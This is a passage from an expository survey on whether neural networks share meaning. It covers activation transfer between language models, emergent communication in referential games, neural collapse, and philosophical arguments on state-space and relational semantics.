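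*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects stitching to the usual scores by arguing that agreement between two Gram matrices can bound the error of a stitched model. High agreement can therefore predict successful stitching, but stitching can also succeed without high agreement, as it did with the random clusters.

### Moving activations between language models

In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit reported a more direct test for language models, which checks whether an activation vector from one model can influence the text that another generates. The study used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three predict each word fragment from the preceding text, while the part of FLAN-T5 used in the study reads the whole text at once.

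He trained a small network, the projector, to convert one model's middle-layer state for a question into the other model's state for the same question. He then tested it on 20 new questions. For the three pairs without FLAN-T5, the converted state was closest to the correct one 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. Untrained projectors reached 5 to 15 percent. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the trained projector scored exactly at chance.

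The next experiment tested the effect on generated text.

1. Convert the source model's state for a question.
2. Give the target model the prompt "Answer:" and replace its middle-layer state at the last position with the converted one.
3. Let the target generate 25 word fragments.
4. Compute the target's representation of the generated text and check which of the 20 questions lies closest to it.

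Each pair had 30 trials, with three random seeds for each of ten questions. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the converted state of an unrelated question.

| Source and target | Correct question retrieved | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 had a significant effect, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. Even this result is fragile, because the statistical test treats the 30 trials as independent although each question appears three times. The seven successes could come from as few as three questions. If all three favored the real state, the p-value would be 0.25 before correction.

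The two failures are also inconclusive. Mistral was the target in both, and the states had converted well, so successful conversion did not guarantee an effect on the text. But the choice of layer, the model's reduced numerical precision or the insertion method might have blocked an effect that would appear in another setup.

Even the successful transfers rarely produced an answer to the original question. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. A question about how many wheels a bicycle has led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the activation pattern had a causal effect in the second model, but that this does not show its meaning transferred.

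## Can agents communicate successfully without sharing meanings?

Cárdenas Piepereit inserted activations into a model that had never been trained to receive them. Researchers who study emergent communication start from more favorable conditions. They train two networks, called agents, to exchange symbols until the two can solve a task together. The symbols start without meaning, so any meaning they acquire comes from training.

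The usual task is the referential game, which derives from the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions. A speaker sees a target image and sends a symbol or a short sequence of symbols. A listener uses this message to pick the target from several candidates, and both agents receive a reward if the choice is right.

Researchers can measure three things in referential games. Task success is how often the listener picks the target. Symbol agreement is how often two agents use the same symbol for the same input. Internal alignment is how similarly the agents' representations arrange the inputs, usually measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). Many studies measure only task success and infer the other two from it.

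### Communicating about noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) examined what agents' image representations contain after the agents learn to play a communication game. The game used photographs of 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets, and a pretrained image classifier first turned each photograph into a vector. The speaker saw two photographs of different concepts, a target and a distractor, and sent the listener one of 100 symbols. In the same-image game, the listener saw the same two photographs in random order. In the different-image game, it saw two other photographs of the same concepts, which should make surface details less useful.

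They trained 100 pairs of agents on each game from different starting weights and counted a run as successful if the agents earned at least 80 percent of the possible reward. The table gives the average RSA between the agents and between each agent and the classifier's vectors.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
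| Same images, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful agents' representations matched each other almost perfectly but had moved away from the classifier's arrangement, in which photographs of one concept lie close together. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the speaker, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

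The agents also succeeded when Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise. The best pair from the same-image game succeeded 95 percent of the time, and the best pair from the different-image game 87 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. For more than 99 percent of the noise pairs, swapping the target and the distractor changed the speaker's preferred symbol. This suggests that a symbol expressed a comparison between the two candidates. For example, a code with symbols for "the brighter one" and "the darker one" would work as well for noise as for photographs.

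However, it is too strong to conclude that the agents captured no conceptual properties. Agents that represent concepts could also succeed on noise, because a representation of how beaver-like an image is could rank two noise images. After the same-image game, photographs of the same concept were still 0.57 standard deviations more alike than average in the speaker's representations, compared with 1.94 in the input. In the different-image game, the best pair of agents chose correctly 83 percent of the time although the two saw different photographs. The speaker must have conveyed something common to photographs of the same concept, even if it was only a typical background color.

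### Keeping agents close to the images

In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) found the same drift when DINOv2 supplied the image vectors. They used 1,200 everyday photographs, distractors from the target's own category, and 15 sets of starting weights. As the agents learned, their image representations became more similar to each other and less similar to the DINOv2 vectors. This happened with all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with two other image models.

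The result also affects how to interpret topographic similarity, a common measure of structure in messages. This measure is the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among the corresponding messages. Researchers often read a high value as a sign that agents build complex messages from meaningful parts. In this study, however, topographic similarity correlated at 0.84 with the RSA between agents, so a change to the game that raises it may do so only because the agents have become more alike.

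Kouwenhoven and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss, where $s$, $l$ and $i$ stand for speaker, listener and input:

$$L = (1 - \mathrm{RSA}_{sl}) + (1 - \mathrm{RSA}_{si}) + (1 - \mathrm{RSA}_{li})$$

The penalty stopped the drift without reducing task success, but the agents still communicated about noise better than chance. They also did not improve on Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions contain the same words in different orders, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. Representations close to the input evidently do not guarantee messages about who did what to whom. But the training games may never have required such messages, in which case the agents had little reason to learn them.

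Changing the game had more effect in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021). The listener had to find the target among 127 distractors, using small photographs from ten categories. Agents that learned to process images from scratch succeeded 94 percent of the time. To test whether messages conveyed the target's category, Mihai and Hare counted how many of the listener's five highest-ranked images belonged to that category. The average was 1.5. A code that identified each photograph perfectly but conveyed nothing about its category would give about 1.4, so the agents had in effect learned a hash, an arbitrary identifier for each image.

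When the speaker and listener instead saw separately cropped and recolored copies, as in contrastive training, success fell to 72 percent and the count rose to 2.0, because a code based on fine details works less well when those details differ. Starting from varied pretrained networks may also help. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) reports that such networks learned a shared code that worked to some extent for new categories, with some evidence that it captured high-level features of objects.

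### Why a random code can be optimal

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that the referential game itself permits arbitrary codes. They call this game the discrimination game and compare it with a reconstruction game, in which the listener sees no candidates and must produce the input from the message alone.

Suppose the speaker gives message $m$ to a share $P(m)$ of all inputs. A perfect listener rules out every candidate that would have received a different message and guesses among the rest. With one distractor, drawn independently of the target, the two have the same message with probability $\sum_m P(m)^2$, and the listener then guesses correctly half the time. So

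$$\text{success} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_m P(m)^2$$

Success is highest when all messages are equally common. The formula includes how many inputs share each message but not which inputs they are. A speaker could therefore assign each message to the same number of randomly chosen inputs and still be optimal if the listener knew the assignment.

In the reconstruction game, the loss is the squared distance between the listener's output and the true input. The listener's best output for a message is the average of all inputs with that message, which leaves an expected loss of

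$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[X \mid m]$$

This is the quantity that k-means, a standard clustering method, minimizes. It is small only if inputs with the same message are close together.

The six inputs in the first worked example show the difference. In model A they lie at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103. Suppose the speaker has two messages.

| Inputs for each message | Success, discrimination | Squared error, reconstruction |
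|---|---|---|
| a, b, c / d, e, f | 75% | 1.6 |
| a, c, e / b, d, f | 75% | 2,224 |
| a / b, c, d, e, f | 64% | 1,975 |

The natural and mixed groupings are equally good for discrimination, but reconstruction error is over a thousand times larger with the mixed grouping. The uneven grouping is worse than the mixed one for discrimination but better for reconstruction.

Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are closer, on average, than two random inputs. Under mild conditions, every optimal code for reconstruction has this property, but an optimal code for discrimination may not. This standard is low enough that even the mixed grouping meets it, because its error of 2,224 is below the overall variance of 2,502. The definition also assumes that distance between inputs reflects a difference in meaning, which is doubtful for raw pixels.

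Their experiments support the contrast but depart from the theory in two ways. Agents sent four-symbol messages, using a vocabulary of ten symbols, about images of simple shapes or handwritten digits (MNIST). The table shows how much inputs with the same message varied, and how much they would vary if inputs were shuffled among messages while keeping the number of inputs per message fixed. Accuracy is how often agents picked the target from 41 candidates.

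| Images and training game | Distinct messages | Accuracy | Variance within messages | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| Digits, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 372 | 1,030 |
| Digits, discrimination | 402 | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 |

In theory, discrimination rewards using as many messages as possible, but agents trained on it used fewer than agents trained on reconstruction. On digits, they were also worse at discrimination than the reconstruction-trained agents. Their codes were not arbitrary, since the variance within messages was 18 percent below the shuffled value on shapes and 31 percent below it on digits. For reconstruction, the reductions were 48 and 64 percent.

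The proof allows a listener that can learn any assignment. Real networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, which probably makes a random code hard to learn and even harder to apply to new images. The theorem shows that agents can succeed at discrimination with a meaningless code, but it does not show that training will produce one.

### Opposite interpretations

Two agents can also succeed every time while using the same symbol in opposite ways. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Successful Misunderstandings* with a game that has two states and two actions. The speaker sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the listener, who is in another room and opens or closes a switch. The agents take turns in these roles. Each light has one correct action, but neither agent knows which. Both observe the signal and the reward, but only the speaker sees the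 light and only the listener sees the action.

Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. The agents could settle on sending "x" for red and opening the switch in response, and use a second signal for green and closing it.

| Speaker | Sends "x" for | Listener's response to "x" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | B opens the switch | correct |
| B | green | A closes the switch | correct |

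Every exchange succeeds, but A would wrongly close the switch if it received its own signal for red. Kondylidis and colleagues therefore check whether the speaker would have responded to its own signal as the listener did. Across 1,000 runs of the game, pairs earned the maximum reward after 10,000 rounds, but the speaker's response matched the listener's only 49 percent of the time. In most runs, the responses matched in either nearly every round or almost none.

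These agents arguably do understand each other. Each direction of communication has a consistent code, but the two codes differ, as when two people each speak their own language and understand the other's. This causes problems when a third agent joins, because "x" then means red when A sends it and green when B does, and the agents do not keep track of who is speaking. After another 10,000 rounds, groups of three earned only 80 percent of the maximum reward on average. Pairs that had used signals the same way recovered, but most of the others did not.

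When three agents all interacted from the beginning, the match was 98 percent. To see why, let $s_A$ be the code that A uses when speaking and $h_A$ the code it uses when listening. A and B communicate successfully only if $h_B = s_A$ and $h_A = s_B$, which allows $s_A$ and $s_B$ to differ. A third agent C must understand both of them, so $h_C = s_A$ and $h_C = s_B$, and therefore $s_A = s_B$. The same holds for every other pair, so all speaking and listening codes must be equal. If A and C never interact, B can still use one code for speaking and another for listening. In such groups the match was again only 50 percent, although the reward was 99 percent of the maximum.

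An agent's design can also tie the code it speaks to the code it understands. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) use the same parameters for speaking and listening, and train each listener to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. They report task success separately from conventionality, which is the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene. They find that more conventional languages are easier to learn.

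### Codes that only one team can read

The three-agent argument does not apply to teams that never interact. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained 25 teams from different starting weights. In each team, a simulated aircraft sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. At each step, the aircraft can send one of four symbols.

The original teams reached the goal 98.0 percent of the time. When Chauhan and Bera paired each aircraft with the vehicles from the other 24 teams, giving 600 combinations, success fell to 14.4 percent. If the teams had differed only in which symbol they used for each of the four sectors, one of the 24 possible relabelings would restore full success. The best relabeling they found recovered 17 percent of the lost success, with a 95 percent interval of 13 to 23 percent. A shuffled control, which should destroy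 any real correspondence, still recovered 9 percent.

The codes differed in more than their labels. Within a team, the symbol at a given step predicted the sector correctly 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for always guessing the most common sector. The symbol carried about as much information about the direction the vehicle needed to steer as about the sector. With several symbols per trip, a team can spread its instructions over time in many ways, so no single relabeling would translate one team's code into another's.

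Chauhan and Bera also tried a separate relabeling for each of four contexts, which did slightly worse. This test is uninformative because two of the contexts had only about nine and two time steps of data per pair. A more flexible translation of whole sequences might have recovered more. They used only one family of training algorithms and did not measure internal alignment, so the teams may have represented the sectors similarly and differed only in how they signaled them.

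### Shared names for different representations

In the opposite case, agents come to agree on symbols while their representations hardly become more alike. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), Zhang, Hoang and colleagues had two agents name emotions. The inputs came from recordings of actors expressing eight emotions. One agent's recordings were of male actors and the other's were of female actors. Each agent combined facial movements, sound and a simulated bodily state into a nine-dimensional representation.

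There was no task reward. The speaker proposed one of nine signs for a recording, and the listener compared it with its own current sign. It accepted with probability

$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(z \mid \text{proposed sign})}{P(z \mid \text{own sign})}\right)$$

where $z$ is the listener's representation of the recording. A sign that fits $z$ at least as well as the current one is always accepted, and a worse one only sometimes. The agents then adjusted their categories to the chosen signs and swapped roles.

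The study measured symbol agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when the agents always use the same sign. It measured internal similarity with a score like RSA. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Inputs and measure | No communication | Selective acceptance | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, kappa | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| All inputs, internal similarity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
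| No bodily state, kappa | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| No bodily state, internal similarity | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

With all inputs, communication raised kappa from 0.01 to 0.51, while internal similarity changed by less than its variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues explain that a choice among nine signs conveys at most 3.2 bits, too little to reorganize a representation built from some 25,000 input values. The simulation generated bodily states from the emotion labels, which gave both agents information about the correct category. The comparison without those states is therefore cleaner, and in it kappa rose to 0.38 while internal similarity did not rise.

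The increase in kappa overstates how much the categories converged. Two agents that sorted the recordings identically but numbered their categories independently would also have a kappa near 0, so part of the increase comes from the agents adopting the same numbering. The categories themselves also changed. Their match with the actors' intended emotions, measured by the adjusted Rand index, which ignores numbering, rose from 0.28 to 0.41 for one agent and from 0.21 to 0.35 for the other.

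Internal similarity still limits what agents can share. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) applied a similar acceptance rule to short captions exchanged by agents with fixed image encoders. Agents with different encoders still formed shared captions, but every measure of agreement fell as the encoders became less similar. The least similar pair used fewer and coarser captions, which followed one agent's arrangement of the images more closely than the other's.

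### Which can occur without the others?

The table lists the ways task success, symbol agreement and internal alignment can occur without one another. Experiments support some of these cases, while others are based on constructed examples.

| Present | Missing | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Symbol agreement | Agents that use "x" in opposite ways | Experiment |
| Task success | Internal alignment | One agent arranges ten fruits by color, the other by shape, and both know a name for each | Constructed |
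| Symbol agreement | Task success | Both agents use one symbol for all animals but have to tell dogs from cats | Constructed |
| Symbol agreement | Internal alignment | Emotion naming, with a kappa of 0.51 and an internal similarity of 0.22 | Experiment |
| Internal alignment | Task success | Failed runs of the different-image game, with an RSA of 0.74 | Experiment |
| Internal alignment | Symbol agreement | Two copies of one network that learn separate vocabularies | Constructed |

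Whether any of these cases counts as shared meaning depends on the theory of meaning one accepts.

One can easily construct agents that communicate successfully without internal alignment, but the image games provide no clear example of this. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiments, the successful agents always ended up closely aligned, perhaps because the speaker and listener learned together and the listener compared symbols with images in a single space. One could test whether agents can succeed without alignment by giving the speaker and listener fixed representations with a low RSA, letting them learn only the symbols, and measuring their success on new images.

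## Does meaning need an internal code that has not collapsed?

Two agents can share symbols, as the agents that named emotions did, even if their internal representations are structured differently. But each agent still needs internal states that vary with the situation, because otherwise it would send the same symbol whatever it saw. The dispute is about how much information a code can lose before its states stop meaning anything, and whether the distances between those states matter.

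### How much information survives collapse

Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the internal state that the code assigns to it. The information that the state carries about the input is

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the state, in bits, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the input. A network without noise always gives the same input the same state, so the term $H(Z \mid X)$ is zero. If the states are equally common, the information is then the base-2 logarithm of their number.

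Suppose a network receives 800 equally common inputs, each describing a colored shape. There are two colors and four shapes, and each of the eight combinations has 100 inputs.

| Code | Number of states | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| One state for everything (complete collapse) | 1 | 0 bits |
| One state per color | 2 | 1 bit |
| One state per combination (neural collapse) | 8 | 3 bits |
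| A different random vector for each input | 800 | 9.6 bits |

A fully collapsed code represents every input the same way, so it carries no information about the input. Later layers cannot restore that information because they receive only the collapsed code. Theories of meaning that otherwise disagree widely can accept this limit, so the dispute is about partial collapse.

The random code carries the most information, but that does not make it meaningful. Its vectors are all different and can have a high effective dimension. Yet the vector for a red circle is no closer to the vector for another red circle than to the vector for a blue star, and nothing in the network uses these vectors. An untrained network with varied outputs is similar, though it preserves some of the similarities among its inputs. If avoiding collapse were enough for meaning, the states of such a network would mean as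 much as those of a trained one.

Neural collapse keeps all 3 bits of information about color and shape and discards only the differences among inputs with the same combination. The eight combinations become equally distant points, which requires seven dimensions. A linear classifier can separate any four of these points from the other four, so it can still tell red from blue.

The equal spacing preserves the information about color but does not help a simple rule apply to new combinations. Suppose a later layer learns to tell red from blue using only circles, squares and triangles, by checking whether an input is closer to the average red representation or the average blue one. If the combinations are equally spaced, a red star is equally far from both averages, and the layer can do no better than chance. In a semantic geometry, where inputs that share an attribute lie closer together, the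 star is closer to the red average.

The loss in dimensional collapse depends on noise. If the signal along a direction and the noise both follow Gaussian distributions, with variances $s^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the direction carries

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits. That is 3.3 bits if the signal has 100 times the variance of the noise, and 0.007 bits if it has a hundredth. Without noise, a direction can shrink a great deal and still carry everything it did before.

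### Attribute structure that appears and fades

Long passages of text almost never repeat, so in a language model's training data each one usually has a single next word. Predicting that word resembles classification with one correct label per input, and the theory of neural collapse predicts equally spaced representations for such tasks. But language models do represent similarities between contexts. After "Mary broke the", for example, they favor words for rigid, inanimate objects.

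*Structure Before Collapse* studies this puzzle with small transformers trained on an artificial language of colored shapes, using the 800 inputs and eight combinations described above. Each input had a unique number, a specific color such as dark red, and a specific shape such as small circle. The model had to predict one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. Nothing in the labels showed that RED_CIRCLE has more in common with RED_SQUARE than with BLUE_STAR.

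The researchers trained models with one to eight layers and widths from 4 to 64 for 10,000 passes through the data. During training, they correlated the last layer's Gram matrix with two ideal tables. The attribute table lists how many attributes each pair of inputs shares (2, 1 or 0), and the label table has a 1 for pairs with the same label and a 0 for all others.

After 30 passes, the largest model's Gram matrix resembled the attribute table, and in some models the correlation with that table peaked close to 1. This semantic geometry emerged without direct supervision. As training continued, the correlation with the attribute table declined, the correlation with the label table kept rising, and equal spacing replaced the semantic geometry.

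The correlation with the attribute table is hard to interpret by itself, because the two ideal tables correlate at 0.71. Inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so even a fully collapsed model would seem to match the attribute table fairly well. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Attribute structure again rose early and weakened later, so the early rise did not come only from grouping by label.

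Larger models had both a higher early peak and a more complete collapse, so a lack of room to keep inputs apart does not explain why the models grouped them by attribute. Equal spacing was strongest near the output, while attribute structure could persist in earlier and intermediate layers. A collapsed last layer therefore does not show that the whole network has lost that structure.

Two more complex languages gave a similar but less complete result. In one, the classes of the subject and verb determined the class of the object, and some classes were much more common than others. Some similarity between different labels remained at the end of training, probably because of this imbalance. In the other, the structure of a sentence determined which earlier word set the category of the last word. Groups by category were still faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow models.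 The narrowest model had a width of 8, and 16 equally spaced labels need 15 dimensions.

A simpler model helps explain the sequence. It has one vector for each color, shape and unique number, and represents an input by the sum of its three vectors, scaled to length one. The researchers prove that, if the starting weights favor no label, the first training step changes the unscaled representations of the eight combinations roughly in proportion to

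$$W\,(I + m\,B^{\top}B)$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs per combination, $I$ is the identity matrix, and each entry of $B^{\top}B$ is the number of attributes that two combinations share. The matrix $W$ subtracts the average from each column.

The attribute term has weight $m$ because inputs share attribute vectors. With 100 inputs per combination, 400 inputs adjust the vector for red at every step, while only one input adjusts each number vector. Training therefore moves all red inputs in a common direction first, and the number vectors later let each input move independently. If the output weights are fixed and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the combinations must be equally spaced. Without the scaling to length one, the attribute structure remains even at the end of training.

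Collapse in the simple model also depends on the unique numbers. Without them, the eight combinations would span at most five dimensions, too few for equal spacing. Real passages of text are also unique, but because they combine familiar words in new ways, not because each contains a symbol that appears nowhere else. Transformers can learn a separate response to each combination without such symbols, but the unique numbers may make collapse easier in the artificial languages than in real text.

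The training procedure also differed from that of most language models, which see much of their text only once and predict a word at every position. The experiments show that semantic geometry can precede collapse, but not that a language model's representations would develop the same way.

### How overlapping predictions preserve structure

Semantic geometry can last if contexts share possible next words. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" may continue with "skyscrapers", "beaches" or "restaurants", but is unlikely to continue with "sun". A context about another city that shares some of these continuations would get a similar representation, even if the two contexts had no words in common.

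In a simple example, there are four possible next words, with equally long and equally spaced vectors. In each context, two of the words have a probability of 45 percent each and the other two have 5 percent each. If the model computes probabilities from inner products, as language models usually do, the relative log probabilities determine how the contexts are arranged. The table gives the cosine between the representations of two contexts.

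| Likely next words in the two contexts | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Both the same | 1 |
| One in common | 0 |
| None in common | −1 |

If each context instead had one correct word, any two contexts with different correct words would have a cosine of −1/3, however similar the contexts were. When predictions overlap, the graded arrangement already gives the correct probabilities, so longer training does not erase it.

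The overlap comes most directly from short contexts, which often repeat with different continuations. *Structure Before Collapse* leaves open whether these few short contexts help organize the many long ones. Training on each passage only once may have a similar effect. A model that cannot memorize a passage's next word does best by spreading probability over the plausible next words, and similar passages have similar plausible next words.

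### Meaning as position in a space

Whether losing semantic geometry also means losing meaning depends on what gives a state its meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept's content comes from its position in a space of possible states, a view his critics named state-space semantics. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss his example of face recognition, in which each axis stands for a feature such as nose width, each face has a position, and faces that look alike lie close together. On this theory, neural collapse would damage meaning. If the states for dogs are as far from the states for cats as from the states for trucks, the concept of a dog is no more like the concept of a cat than it is like the concept of a truck.

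Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity of content can replace sameness of content. Being in a coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. A theory that assigns "dead" only a range of similar properties therefore cannot determine when the sentence is true. Such a theory also explains behavior poorly, since someone who wants a diamond may refuse an imitation that looks almost the same.

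They also ask what gives the axes their meaning. If a face's content depends on its position along the axis for nose width, something must make that axis represent nose width. Appealing to positions on further axes would raise the same question about those axes. Churchland could answer that noses cause the activity along the axis, but then the state for "dog" could get its meaning from being caused by dogs, and its position would not be needed to explain that meaning.

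The theory also needs a way to tell how similar two people's concepts are when they have different axes. For example, one person might locate Nebraska partly by its distance from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara.

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) proposes comparing distances between points instead of axes. On their account, two points represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their respective spaces. Like representational similarity analysis, their method correlates the two tables of distances, so it can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

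The researchers tested it on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four formats, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three formats encoded each sample's light measurements, as decimal numbers, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity. The fourth gave each sample only a serial number, in an order that kept samples of one color together. They trained five networks on each format, all with three hidden neurons.

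Correlations were above 0.87 between networks trained on the same format and above 0.8 between networks trained on different formats of the light measurements. Correlations with the networks trained on serial numbers were somewhat lower. In another experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another and 0.23 with their inputs, so their agreement did not come from copying the inputs.

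Laakso and Cottrell conclude that they have found a criterion for similar content, but the shared labels could explain much of the result. All the networks learned the same five colors, and grouping the samples by color would by itself make the distances similar across networks. In the experiment with different numbers of neurons, the correlation between networks trained on measurements and networks trained on serial numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, but it could also mean that networks can learn the same categories while arranging them differently.

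Churchland called their method a decisive answer to his critics, but Fodor and Lepore object that it compares neural spaces, whose axes are neurons, instead of semantic spaces, whose axes are properties such as nose width. A match between two neural spaces would show similar content only if similar brain states always had similar content, and Churchland gives no argument for that.

One of their counterexamples is weaker. They imagine two people who agree on how hard, black and heavy rocks are, but one of them also considers rocks more animate than turtles. This is a problem for a measure that compares only the axes both people share. But the extra axis would change the distances between rocks and other things, so Laakso and Cottrell's correlation would fall. The demand for an argument connecting neural similarity to content remains, and it applies equally to modern agreement scores.

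### Newman's objection

One possible argument is that a representation resembles what it is about, in the sense that relations between internal states correspond to relations in the world. Townsend (2023) examines such accounts in neural networks by extending Laakso and Cottrell's method. This idea faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

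In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can infer the structure of the physical world from our perceptions, but not its intrinsic qualities. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman defined structure precisely. Two systems have the same structure if one can pair their members so that a relation holds between members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, a drawing of dots and lines has the same structure as a group of people if one can pair each dot with a person so that a line joins two dots exactly when the corresponding people know each other.

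The objection is that almost anything has a given structure if we can choose the relation freely. For example, we can pair any four objects with the dots in any four-dot drawing, then define a relation that holds between two objects exactly when a line joins their dots. Saying that the world has a certain structure under some relation therefore conveys only how many things it contains.

A defender of Russell could exclude artificial relations, which are just lists of the pairs they connect. Newman replies that genuine relations are almost as easy to find. Suppose four events have the names $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the desired structure connects $a to each of the others but none of the others to one another. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure, and although it is trivial, it is more than a list. The defender would have to exclude unimportant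 relations as well, and Newman sees no criterion for importance when we know only which things the relations connect.

Russell replied to Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the published text is missing a crucial "not", which affects how we understand Russell's view of the challenge.

The objection does not make agreement between two models trivial, because researchers fix the relation in advance, as a distance or inner product between activations. They also pair the states that both models produce for the same input. If they could choose the relation freely, any two models with enough distinct states would match. Fitting a linear map between the models' activations allows some of that freedom.

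Newman's objection applies to a different claim, that a model's states have the same structure as reality. This claim is informative only if it specifies which relation in reality it means. Newman's own remedy is to assume that we directly know one relation, which events are close to one another in the causal order. The formal version of the Platonic hypothesis also specifies a relation, how often observations occur together. This makes it a substantive claim about the world's statistics, but the states' connection to those observations comes from training, not from their structure alone.

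### Relabelings that preserve every distance

Equal spacing creates a specific problem for theories on which meaning depends only on the relations between states. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between states $i$ and $j$, and let $\pi$ be a relabeling that exchanges some of the states. The relabeling preserves all distances if

$$D(\pi(i), \pi(j)) = D(i,j) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

If meaning depended only on distances, any two states that such a relabeling exchanges would have to mean the same thing.

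Three equally spaced points can be labeled in six ways, all of which give the same distances between labels. In a fully collapsed classifier with the labels "cat", "dog" and "truck", all three states would therefore have the same relational meaning. If the distances are instead 1 from cat to dog, 2 from dog to truck and 2.5 from cat to truck, only the original labeling preserves them. The dog, for example, is the only point with distances 1 and 2 to the others.

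The colored shapes fall between these cases. With semantic geometry, swapping the two colors and reordering the four shapes still preserves the distances, which gives $2 \times 24 = 48$ relabelings. One can tell from the distances that the inputs differ in a two-way attribute and a four-way attribute, but not that the two-way attribute is color or which value is red. The last column of the table shows how many points one must identify by other means before the distances determine the rest.

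| Arrangement | Relabelings that preserve distances | Points to identify from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Three points, equally spaced | 6 | 2 |
| Three points at distances 1, 2 and 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight colored shapes, equally spaced | 40,320 | 7 |
| Eight colored shapes, arranged by shared attributes | 48 | 3 |

A purely relational theory of meaning therefore requires some internal states to be closer together than others, and neural collapse removes these differences in distance. A defender of the theory could include other relations, such as which state leads to which in reasoning, and these might distinguish states that distances do not.

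Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, show that uneven distances can be enough to match two systems. They placed points at random in a plane and made a second system by copying the points with small random shifts. Their program received only the distances within each system and had to find which points corresponded. It gave a strength to every possible pair of points, one from each system, and repeatedly adjusted it. A pair became stronger if its points had similar distances to points that already seemed to match, and weaker if either point had a better partner.

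With noise of 0.3 percent, the program matched every point in fewer than half of the runs with 3 points, 74 percent of those with 5 and 92 percent of those with 15. Larger systems were easier because each point had more distances to distinguish it. In systems of 15 points with twice the noise, the program found 31 percent of the correct matches. A strong hint about one true match raised this well above 35.6 percent, the most it could have reached if the hint had affected only that match.

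The success rates in these simulations do not carry over to real image and text models, because the noise was far smaller than the differences between those models and because randomly placed points are almost never symmetric. Goldstone and Rogosky stress that matching two systems does not determine what either is about. For example, three villages 1, 2 and 2.5 kilometers apart would match the cat, dog and truck perfectly.

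Something outside the code can supply the missing connection. *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* describes causal theories, on which "dog" means dog because dogs, and not protons, cause people to say it. Photographs of dogs cause one state of a collapsed classifier and photographs of trucks cause another, so on such a theory the two states can differ in meaning, even though the classifier's states are equally spaced and exchanging these two would preserve every distance. The two states can also differ in meaning on a theory based on use, because one leads to the answer "dog" and the other to "truck".

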